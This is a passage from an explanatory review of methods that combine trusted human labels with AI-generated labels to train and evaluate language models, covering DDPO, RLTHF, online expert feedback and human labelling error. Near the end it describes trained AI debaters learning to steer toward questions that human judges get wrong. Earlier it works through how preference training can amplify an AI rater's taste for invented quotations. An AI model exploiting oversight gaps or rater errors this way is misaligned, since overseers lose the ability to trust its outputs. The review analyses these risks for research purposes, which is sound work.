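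Mallen and Belrose divide the budgets into three regimes. With a very small budget ("quantity-dominant"), it is best to buy only noisy labels, because the model can't learn much from the few trusted labels the money would buy. With a medium budget ("mixed"), the model can learn nearly all it can from noisy labels, and trusted labels then improve it more per dollar. With a large budget ("quality-dominant"), there are enough trusted labels to train the model fully, so noisy labels are a waste of money. The boundaries are approximate. When results were averaged over five tasks instead of three, buying only trusted labels was already best at about $1,024.

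The pattern depended on the quality of the noisy labels, but not much on their price. When a larger Qwen model wrote them, noisy labels alone did better and there was less reason to mix. These results also leave out the cost of training the labeller. Both Qwen models had first trained on 8,000 correct labels for each task, which at a dollar each would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving this out is reasonable if Qwen stands in for an AI rater that already exists, but not if developers have to train their own.

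How the developers use the labels can matter as much as the mix. Adding two examples with noisy labels to the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65, and from 82% to 84% at $1,025. In another variant, the trusted labels were for the items the model was least certain about after the first stage of training. Accuracy was then 79% instead of 77% at $257, but that difference is small enough to be chance, and the method would require people to label items between two stages of training.

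Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On yes/no versions of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, with noisy labels that were 70% accurate, 256 or 1,024 trusted labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten trusted examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so noisy labels did not help at any budget. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence about scale, because GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made MMLU especially easy for it.

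If the trend continues, current models would need very few trusted labels for tasks they can already do, and noisy labels would rarely be worth adding. Mallen and Belrose expect their results to hold best for such tasks, where a few examples show the model which question to answer instead of teaching it the answers. A strong model may already be able to tell whether a historical claim is true, but it is less likely to be able to tell how much detail a particular company's customers want. Learning this could take more labels.

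### Labels from newer AI raters

Rules produced most of the noisy labels in the first two studies, and rules may make different mistakes from an AI rater. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write keyword rules. These covered more items than human-written rules on three of the four tasks, but were less accurate on all four. On Banking77, GPT-4o's rules covered 98% of the items with 62% accuracy, while the human-written rules covered 58% with 81% accuracy. This reveals little about GPT-4o as a rater, since a keyword rule can use only a small part of the model's knowledge.

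Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, come closer to repeating the control with an AI rater. Their task was to decide whether a tweet describes a specific cyber threat. Two experts had labelled 1,497 tweets for training, and Llama-3.3-70B labelled another 11,451. The researchers trained four small language models on the human labels, on the AI labels and on both together, and tested them on 400 other tweets:

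| Model | Human labels alone (F1) | AI labels alone (F1) | Both (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

Adding more than seven times as many AI labels as human ones made three of the four models slightly worse, probably because of a systematic error in the AI labels. The models trained with AI labels found about as many of the real threats as the others did, but more of the tweets they flagged were irrelevant. Llama also called too many tweets relevant on a sample of human-labelled tweets, and the models seem to have learned this tendency from it.

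The differences are small, and with only five training runs per model, no comparison between two sets of labels could have reached statistical significance. Kurniawan and colleagues also removed the tweets on which the experts disagreed, which made the human labels unusually clean. Most importantly, they mixed the two kinds of label in a single training stage, so only about one label in nine was human. Zhu and colleagues found that other ways of combining clean and noisy labels did considerably worse than clean fine-tuning, so finishing training on the 1,497 human labels might have worked better.

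Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to AI labels in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They trained four small models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. With 3,800 labels from each source, three models did about as well on GPT-5.2's labels as on human ones, and the fourth did better on GPT-5.2's. With 24,774 AI labels, three of the four scored 2.4 to 4.5 macro-F1 points higher than with 3,800 human labels. The AI labels cost $28 and the human ones $316.

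But each human label in this comparison came from a single crowdworker, and the workers agreed with one another only moderately, so these were not trusted labels in the sense used here. The test labels were majority votes of at least three workers, so a single vote would often have differed from them. GPT-5.2 may have predicted the majority better than one person could. The experiment therefore shows that many AI labels can beat a smaller number of noisy human ones. Hakimi and colleagues did not train any model on AI and human labels together, so the experiment can't show what AI labels add to trusted ones.

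Models trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for models trained on human labels. A team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss more of the mistakes made by models trained on the AI labels.

GPT-5.2's labels cost about a tenth of a cent each, roughly one-eightieth as much as the crowdworkers', so 10,000 of them cost about as much as 130 human labels. At these prices, developers can usually afford as many AI labels as they want, and the main question is whether adding them makes the model better or worse.

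Filtering the AI labels can reduce the risk. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) kept only labels on which three language models agreed when matching company reports to accounting rules. Training on 4,930 of these pairs gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. Training on the AI labels gave better results on rules absent from the training data, but the test included only 25 of those. The three models can still agree on a wrong label. This comparison, too, trained on each kind of label separately.

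A direct test would train a model on AI labels and then on trusted labels, and compare the result with training on trusted labels alone, using trusted sets of several sizes. Suitable data exist for at least one task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides TRIVIA+, a dataset with clean labels and several noisy versions. One noisy version comes from an AI rater that was right 74.9% of the time, and another from flipping labels at random. Researchers could use these two versions to test whether an AI rater's systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones.

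## Does the correction work when AI preferences train a language model?

Subtracting an average gap from AI scores leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't help a model that learns from preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead applies residual correction to the training loss. The corrected models came close to models trained entirely on human labels. However, most of the experiments used random errors, and none included a control trained on the trusted labels alone.

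### The corrected loss

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to response y to a prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that its starting version gives. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where

m = β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ].

The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. Reversing the label reverses the sign of m. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version.

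Debiased DPO (DDPO) needs both an AI label and a human label for each of n trusted pairs. Its loss is

(average DPO loss on the N AI labels) − (1/n) × sum over the trusted pairs of w_i × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label),

where the weight w_i equals one if the trusted pairs come from the same source as the others. This is prediction-powered inference with losses in place of scores.

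A short calculation, which Xia and colleagues do not give, shows what the second part does. When the AI rater and people agree on a trusted pair, its two losses are equal and cancel. When they disagree, let m_i be the margin in favour of the response that people chose. The loss is −log σ(−m_i) with the AI label and −log σ(m_i) with the human one. Because σ(m)/σ(−m) equals e^m, the difference is exactly m_i, and so

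DDPO loss = (average DPO loss on the N AI labels) − (1/n) × sum over the disagreements of w_i m_i.

The model learns from the AI labels as usual, while each disagreement pushes it towards the response that people chose.

The earlier rater that favours length disagreed with people on 45 of 200 trusted pairs. People preferred the shorter answer in 40 of these and the longer one in 5. If the model again learns only the probability that the longer answer is better, training on the AI labels alone would give a probability of 67%. The disagreements lower this by (40 − 5)/200, or 17.5 points, to 49.5%, the same result as subtracting the average gap. A model that can distinguish slightly longer answers from much longer ones gets a separate correction for each kind of pair. DDPO therefore avoids the main weakness of a single confusion matrix, provided there are enough trusted pairs of each kind.

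The formula also creates a risk that the model could memorise the 45 pairs without learning what is wrong with the rater. An AI label has less effect on training as the model learns it, but the effect of a disagreement stays the same. With 200 trusted labels and 10,000 AI labels, each disagreement counts as much as 100 AI labels at the start of training, and relatively more later. The loss also has no minimum, because a model that can recognise the 45 pairs individually can keep raising their margins. The developers would have to stop training before the model memorises them.

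*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to train image generators and shows that it is equivalent to changing the labels. A label is normally 1 if the first image wins and 0 if it loses. If one pair in five has a human label, and a person preferred the first image where the AI rater preferred the second, that pair's label becomes 5. Pham and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average, whatever errors the rater makes. But the proof applies to a fixed model. Training searches for the model with the lowest loss on one particular set of pairs, so it can still fit chance patterns in that set.

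### Trusted pairs from another source

Developers may want to use existing human labels for responses that a different model wrote. The weight for such a pair is

w = [π_AI(y₁ | x) / π_H(y₁ | x)] × [π_AI(y₂ | x) / π_H(y₂ | x)],

where π_AI is the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses and π_H is the one that wrote the trusted responses. A pair that π_AI would have written six times as often as π_H counts six times. Weighting by selection probability does the same for an average score.

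These weights can become extreme for long responses, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If π_AI gives each word a 1% higher probability, the ratio for a 200-word response is about 7, and the weight for a pair of such responses is about 54. A few trusted pairs could then determine most of the correction. The DDPO experiments didn't test this, because the trusted pairs were a random sample of the AI-labelled ones, so every weight should have been one.

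Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible one. The loss is at most proportional to

(1/(βε)) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ],

where v measures the complexity of the models that training can produce, and ν is the rate at which the rater disagrees with people. If ν falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many trusted labels give the same second term. Errors in the weights also matter less when the rater is accurate. The formula is no use for calculating how many labels a project needs, because ε can be no larger than the smallest probability that the starting model gives to any response. For text of any length, that is almost zero.

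### Results on three tasks

To imitate AI feedback, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a set of reliably labeled pairs. They then restored the original labels for a random fifth of the pairs to form the trusted set. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the original labels. In a further experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, took the place of human labelers. Their labels matched on 62.43% of pairs.

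The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won. The comparison was with the model before preference training for film reviews and with a reference response from the dataset for the other tasks. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random.

| Task | Before preference training | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
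| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.84% | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 30.18% | 45.50% | 63.88% | 62.09% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.00% | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.48% | 58.99% | 68.72% | 68.52% |
| Dialogue, weak model as rater, temperature 0.1 | 48.27% | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |
| Dialogue, weak model as rater, temperature 0.7 | 50.73% | 74.49% | 79.81% | 84.47% |

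In dialogue at temperature 0.1, DDPO closed 92% of the gap between mixed and fully reliable labels when the errors were random flips, but only 60% when the weak model was the rater. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including who judged the results, but the weak model's errors are closer to those developers would face.

### Random flips and the missing control

Random flips are a poor test of a method for removing bias, because at this rate they weaken the preferences in the labels without reversing them. Robust DPO, which corrects for a single flip rate, would have suited these errors, but Xia and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

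The source of the "human" labels also varied. People supplied them in the summary and dialogue experiments with random flips, and GPT-4o-mini supplied them for film reviews. In the weak-rater experiment, Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the final responses. That result therefore shows that DDPO can move a model from one AI rater's preferences towards another's, but it provides little evidence about human preferences.

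The main missing comparison is with a model trained only on the trusted labels, a control that often matched noisy-label methods in the previous section. The trusted sets were large. The one for film reviews had 5,000 pairs, a fifth of the 25,000 training prompts. If a model trained on 5,000 reliable labels performs nearly as well as one trained on 25,000, the AI labels may have contributed little to DDPO's closeness to the fully labelled model.

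This control may do well, because a full correction with a weak rater can be less precise than the trusted labels alone. For an average preference, if people prefer each response half the time and the rater errs equally often in both directions, the correction helps only when the rater agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs. The flipped labels agreed on 60% and the weak model on about 62%. Real raters can also fall below 75%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that an AI rater matched human votes on only 68.12% of 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A language model learns far more than one average, so this calculation doesn't settle whether the control would do well, but it makes the missing control more important.

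Xia and colleagues theoretically compare their approach with using human labels alone, but only for a second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO). The proof assumes that the rater's error shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, which a persistent bias would not do.

DIPO directly estimates how often people would prefer the model's responses to those of its starting version. It drops DPO's assumption that each response has a reward and that the difference in rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. During training, the model writes new responses, the AI rater compares them with the starting version's, and DIPO subtracts a weighted gap between the rater's preferences and the human labels on the trusted pairs. Its error bound includes the product of the rater's error and the error in the weights, so a small error in either one limits the effect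 of the other.

DIPO beat the uncorrected version of the same method, but Sampled IPO, a simpler method with no bias correction, beat DIPO in four of six comparisons on summaries and dialogue. In one set of summaries at temperature 1.0, Sampled IPO had a win rate of 74.55% and DIPO 67.83%. DIPO+, a variant that gives the human labels extra weight, beat plain DIPO in every test, by up to 8.1 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the trusted labels. In two of the three sets of summary and dialogue tests, the "human" was Qwen3-1.7B, the same model that served as the unreliable rater for DDPO.

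### Asking people about suspicious pairs

Developers could also use human labels to find and replace wrong AI labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a reward model on AI labels, then ranks all the pairs by how strongly the model's scores support the label. Near the bottom of the ranking, the scores contradict the label even though the model was trained on it, which suggests that the label is wrong. People label some of these pairs, and the method automatically reverses the most strongly contradicted labels.

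The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that looked safest. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. With GPT-4o as the first rater, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging the trained models against the same model before DPO, the win rates were:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
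| GPT-4o, with some random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, which still required about 9,700 and 6,500 labels. The comparison with random selection also overstates the benefit of choosing suspicious pairs, because the random version neither repeated the human labels nor dropped doubtful AI ones. When Xu and colleagues removed those two steps, five rounds of targeted human labels raised RLTHF's accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when both steps were included.

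The "human" labels also came partly from a model. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed those it contradicted, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They argue that this corrects more mistakes than it introduces, and a model trained on the altered dialogue labels did win more often than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%). But it also makes the labels easier for another reward model to learn, which favours RLTHF.

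RLTHF relies on wrong labels looking unusual, but systematic errors may not. In the 200 trusted pairs from the length example, the AI rater chose the longer answer 135 times and was right in 95 of them, or 70%. It chose the shorter answer 65 times and was right in 60, or 92%. A reward model that learned only about length from these labels would favour longer answers, so its scores would make the choices of shorter answers look suspicious, although those choices are more reliable. RLTHF might then automatically reverse some correct labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check under 0.1% of the data, sampled from the region where the reward model agrees most strongly with the labels. This could catch a severe bias, but probably not a moderate one. In their data, GPT-4o's mistakes were concentrated among the suspicious pairs, so the method suited that rater.

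### Repairing the training examples

The example responses that a model learns to imitate before preference training can be wrong too. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes using comparisons to repair the examples. The method splits the examples into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new responses to the prompts in the other half, so that it can't just repeat mistakes it has memorised. A rater compares each new response with the existing one and keeps whichever seems better, replacing up to 15% of the examples per round in most experiments. A fresh model then trains on the repaired set.

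In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions to school maths problems and judged the comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from it. After four rounds, accuracy was 37.9% with iterative label refinement, 34.1% with DPO and 33.9% with robust DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that robust DPO did not help because the small model's errors were systematic, while the formula assumes that labels are flipped at random.

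They trace DPO's poor results to the choice of β. A small β let the model change enough to fix mistakes from its first stage of training, but also let it exploit mistakes in the comparisons. A large β limited both. When a perfect judge made the comparisons, a small β worked well. Iterative label refinement avoids this trade-off because each new model starts from the original pretrained model.

The method still depends on the rater. Replacing examples with new responses without comparing them made the models worse, and a rater that favoured length would tend to replace short examples with long ones. Reliable comparisons gave much larger improvements, so making these comparisons could be a good use of trusted labels when the training examples are poor. In a small study, online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 examples and up to a minute for each comparison. Two rounds of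 refinement improved the model more than DPO did. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable even under time pressure, so the study mainly tested how the method handles bad examples and doesn't show what would happen if the comparisons were biased.

### Outputs that the trusted set never covered

DDPO, RLTHF and ordinary DPO learn from a fixed set of responses, usually written by the model before preference training. Training then changes what the model writes, so a mistake that was too rare to appear in the trusted set can become common if the AI rater rewards it.

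For a given reward r, the model that DPO aims for gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and the AI rater prefers these responses to otherwise equal ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the formula multiplies the odds of an invented quotation by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The share of responses that contain an invented quotation rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Real training usually stops well before this point, but even part of this increase would be serious.

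A set of 10,000 AI-labelled pairs would contain about 20 responses with an invented quotation, which may be enough for the model to learn the rater's preference. A set of 200 trusted pairs contains only 400 responses, and there is a 67% chance that none of them has an invented quotation. The correction would then contain no information about this error. DIPO weights the trusted pairs to match the current model, but no weight can add a kind of response that the trusted set lacks. If the set did contain one example, its weight could become very large. The theory behind both DDPO and DIPO assumes that such ratios stay within fixed limits, which rules this out.

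### Collecting fresh labels during training

The remedy is to label what the model writes as it changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study this for "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective test of quality and which few people can judge well. A cheap AI rater scores the model's outputs during training, and an expert periodically corrects the rater:

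1. The expert writes critiques of outputs from the current model and scores them.
2. The cheap rater learns from these critiques, through new instructions in its prompt or through fine-tuning.
3. The model trains against the cheap rater's scores by reinforcement learning.
4. After a fixed number of steps, or when the expert's scores start to fall, the process returns to step 1.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each trained model also served as its own cheap rater. Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using around 100,000 of them, and measured how much of that improvement the cheaper methods recovered:

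| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rater, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rater updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert labels | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Rater updated by fine-tuning | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Changing the prompt helped with stories but not with research plans, where the rater did about as well without updates. Fine-tuning worked on both. A story rater trained on the expert's scores without the written critiques became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update, even with as many labels as the version that recovered the full improvement.

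One test by Ye and Benton bears directly on the shift in outputs. They took the fine-tuned story raters from successive rounds and used each to train a new model from the beginning. All the raters agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting model's, but after several hundred steps, the later raters agreed with the expert more. Training with the second- or third-round rater recovered the full improvement, while training with the first-round rater, which had been fine-tuned only on the starting model's outputs, did not. The later raters had also learned from more labels, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of which outputs were labeled from the effect of how many were. Still, the raters' similar agreement at the start suggests that which outputs were labeled mattered more.

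Testing a rater on the original trusted set can therefore miss the problem. Developers need to check the rater on the current model's outputs, preferably before performance falls, because Ye and Benton found this kind of damage hard to reverse. When they updated the rater through its prompt, they checked 100 outputs with the expert after every 50 training steps. Measuring the correlation between the rater's scores and the expert's took about 1,000 labels. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was still positive.

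Choosing which outputs to label helped less than RLTHF's results might suggest. For the prompt-based raters, selecting outputs where the rater's scores varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert, was no better than choosing at random.

These experiments used a language model as the expert, covered only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Human experts may be less consistent, and they cost far more than a language model. For stories, even the smallest fine-tuning schedule, which recovered about 80% of the improvement, used 3,000 expert critiques at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 training steps.

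## What happens when the trusted labels are wrong or disputed?

Every correction described so far treats the human label as the truth. If people make mistakes, the correction moves the AI result towards those mistakes.

Take again the 200 trusted pairs in which an AI rater favoured longer answers, and suppose that people favour them too, though less strongly:

| Truly better | AI rater picks | People pick | Pairs | Who is wrong |
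|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | Longer | 75 | Nobody |
| Shorter | Longer | Longer | 20 | Both |
| Shorter | Longer | Shorter | 40 | AI rater only |
| Shorter | Shorter | Longer | 5 | People only |
| Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | 60 | Nobody |

The longer answer is actually better in 37.5% of pairs. The AI rater picks it in 67.5% and people pick it in 50%, so residual correction subtracts the 17.5-point difference and reports 50%. This removes the 40 mistakes that only the AI rater made, keeps the 20 shared ones, and adds the 5 that only people made. The error still falls from 30 points to 12.5. But if the rater had picked the longer answer only 45% of the time, the correction would have increased the error from 7.5 points to 12.5.

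The same happens in training. In DDPO, pairs on which the AI rater and people agree cancel out, so the 20 shared mistakes produce no correction. The 5 mistakes that only people made push the model towards the wrong answer. A final stage of training on the trusted labels would teach the model all 25 mistakes.

The margin of error does not account for mistakes in the trusted labels. With 10,000 AI labels, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 56%, which excludes the true value.

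### Correcting for known human error rates

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare two uses of human labels, checking a sample of answers directly and calibrating an AI rater that checks the rest. Their main results assume perfect human labels, but they also work out what happens when people err. Let θ be the true pass rate, r the share of all answers that people pass, s the share of good answers that they pass and α the share of bad ones. Treating human labels as the truth gives an error of α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ. If developers know s and α, they can remove it with the Rogan-Gladen correction, using people's error rates in place of the AI rater's:

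θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

In the earlier example, people passed 65% of 200 answers. If they pass 95% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, the true share of good answers is (0.65 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. Dividing by 0.80 also makes the standard error 25% larger, even when the 95% and 15% rates are known exactly.

Usually developers have to estimate these rates from answers that experts have judged as well. Suppose ordinary labellers and experts both judge another 100 random answers, and the experts are always right. The developers could then use the experts' labels in several ways:

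| Method | Remaining bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPI, treating ordinary human labels as correct | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| PPI, then solving for θ with the estimated human error rates | About 0 | 5.0 |
| Average of the 100 expert labels alone | 0 | 4.8 |
| PPI, then subtracting the average gap between ordinary and expert labels | 0 | 4.2 |

Solving for θ does slightly worse here than using only the expert labels. Subtracting a second gap works better and doesn't require the human error rates to be the same for every kind of answer. With so few expert labels, leaving the 2.5-point bias in place would give the smallest typical error (about 3.8 points, counting bias and chance together), but the developers couldn't be sure of that without knowing the bias.

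If nobody knows how reliable the human labelers are, one label per answer isn't enough to determine the true share of good answers. Suppose the developers are confident only that people pass 90–100% of good answers and 0–20% of bad ones. If people pass 65% of all answers, the true share of good answers could be anywhere from 56% to 72%, before allowing for sampling error.

Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the correction for human error is untested. Extra labelling to handle that error would reduce the savings from calibrating an AI rater, which were already rare. Even with perfect labels and an ideal choice of items, calibration needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

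### Mistakes that people and the AI rater share

The correction to the human average works whether or not the AI rater makes the same mistakes. In the example with 200 pairs, people pick the longer answer in all 75 pairs where it is better and in 25 (20%) of the 125 where it is worse, which is 50% of pairs overall. The formula gives (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 37.5%, the true share of pairs where the longer answer is better.

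Developers need a further assumption to estimate the AI rater's error rates, for instance to reuse them on a new model. Choi and colleagues assume that human and AI errors are independent given the truth. Among bad answers, for example, the AI rater must be as likely to pass the ones people fail as the ones people pass. Developers need this assumption because a full description of how the truth, the human label and the AI label occur together takes seven numbers. The table of AI and human labels gives three, and the known human error rates give two. Independence gives the other two by ruling out any link between human and AI errors among good answers and among bad ones.

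In the example, this assumption is false. The AI rater wrongly picked the longer answer in 40 pairs where people correctly picked the shorter one. People correctly pick the shorter answer in 80% of the pairs where it is better, so independence would imply 50 AI mistakes in total, or 40% of the 125 pairs. The rater made 60, or 48%. The calculation also implies that the rater picked the longer answer in 113% of the pairs where it was better. That is impossible, so the problem is visible here, but if the errors were less closely linked, the calculation could give plausible rates that are still wrong. If the developers used the rates from this example on a new set of pairs in which the longer answer is better 60% of the time, they would report 53%.

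Shared mistakes also make the AI rater look more accurate and the corrected average look more precise. The AI agrees with people on 77.5% of the pairs but is right on only 70%. If the AI and people made just as many mistakes, but independently, they would agree on about 69.5%. The corrected average would still be 50%, which is wrong, but its interval would widen to about 43–57%.

Errors in the human labels are plausibly independent of the AI rater's errors when they come from slips of attention. Independence is less plausible when a confident, well-written falsehood can fool both people and models, or when the rater learned from human preferences. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), a workshop paper, reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and unreliable human feedback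 is a major cause.

### Items with more than one defensible label

A human label can also differ from an AI label when neither is wrong. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which one person may consider several ratings reasonable. The item may lack context, or the instructions may define a word such as "toxic" too loosely. Most rating tasks still require a single choice, so the label partly records how the person resolves doubtful cases.

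Suppose people consider 20 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 50 clearly harmless and 30 open to either reading. When forced to choose, they call those 30 harmless. Rater A sees every comment as people do, but calls the 30 ambiguous ones toxic. Rater B sees 10 of the clearly toxic comments as toxic and the other 90 comments as clearly harmless.

| | People | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled toxic, one choice allowed | 20 | 50 | 10 |
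| Agreement with people's single choices | – | 70% | 90% |
| Comments that could reasonably be called toxic | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Standard validation would select B, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic needs A, because B would miss 40 of the 50 comments. Residual correction has the same problem, because it would subtract 30 points from A's toxicity rate even though A's assessment of every comment matches people's.

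Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every label they consider reasonable, and call these labels a response set. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide how to treat the doubtful items. The researchers prove that single choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task tells raters how to resolve every doubtful case. In the example, anywhere from 0 to 80 of the 80 comments that people called harmless could be doubtful.

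Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a rater by its agreement with single labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small was the best when measured by response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

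These "human" response sets were simulated. The existing datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of probabilities from the models, whose estimates differed greatly, running from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The study shows that the effect could be large if people vary as much as models do, but it doesn't measure how much people vary.

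The cheapest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If developers already have single labels, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and estimate how to convert one into the other. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. Considering every option may take raters more effort and so raise the cost of each label.

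People may also disagree because they want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the mix of preferences among annotators, and that finding it requires rankings of at least three responses. If 60% of labels favour the more detailed answer, 60% of people may always want detail, or everyone may slightly prefer it. Correcting towards the human average treats both cases alike, and in the first case it treats the wishes of the other 40% as error.

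### Modelling how people err

The reward-model loss described at the start rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward gap r₁ − r₂ determines how often people prefer response 1 to response 2. One way to allow for unreliable people is to add a reliability parameter a:

probability of preferring response 1 = σ( a(r₁ − r₂) ).

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's reliability on a scale from 0 (labels at random) to 1 (fully committed). When the reward gap between two responses is 1, a fully committed annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.25 picks it 56% of the time. A reward model given these reliability values can recover the same gap from either annotator's labels, though it needs more labels from the less reliable one.

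*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* also adjusts the Bradley-Terry model, based on how well a person's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. For example, someone may judge tone well but lack the knowledge to check a medical claim. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they gave factuality the right weight.

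A reliability parameter alone can't represent a bias towards length, because at any positive value the better response is still the more likely choice. Developers could add a term for the difference in length, but they couldn't tell from the labels alone whether it measures a bias or a real preference for longer answers. They would need outside evidence, such as expert judgements, to estimate the bias.

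*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes the AI system did. If someone praises a program because they wrongly believe the system tested it, the praise is evidence that they value testing, and the training method should not reward the untested program. This could make a misleading label useful, but only if developers know what the person believed.

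### Limiting errors without knowing where they are

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers how to handle human errors that nobody can identify. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In theory, a very long calculation that consulted people at many steps would give a safe answer, and debate is a shortcut that checks only some of those steps. Asking a question repeatedly can average out random human errors, but if people are systematically wrong about something, the calculation has to reach its answer through different questions.

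Irving starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but we don't know which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob may choose a rule that selects up to a fraction ε of possible questions, then replace the human answers to those questions with anything he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers being right.

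The same assumption gives a cautious margin for a corrected score. If people are wrong on at most 5% of answers, the true pass rate is within five points of the human one, so the earlier PPI interval of 59.3–70.7% would widen to 54.3–75.7%. This margin holds whether the human errors raise or lower the pass rate, and regardless of how many the AI rater shares, but collecting more labels won't remove the extra ten points of width.

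Irving points out that the limit on human error depends on which questions it covers. People might err on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters might learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. The same problem can arise when a language model learns to write outputs the trusted set doesn't cover. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to find out how often people answer them correctly.

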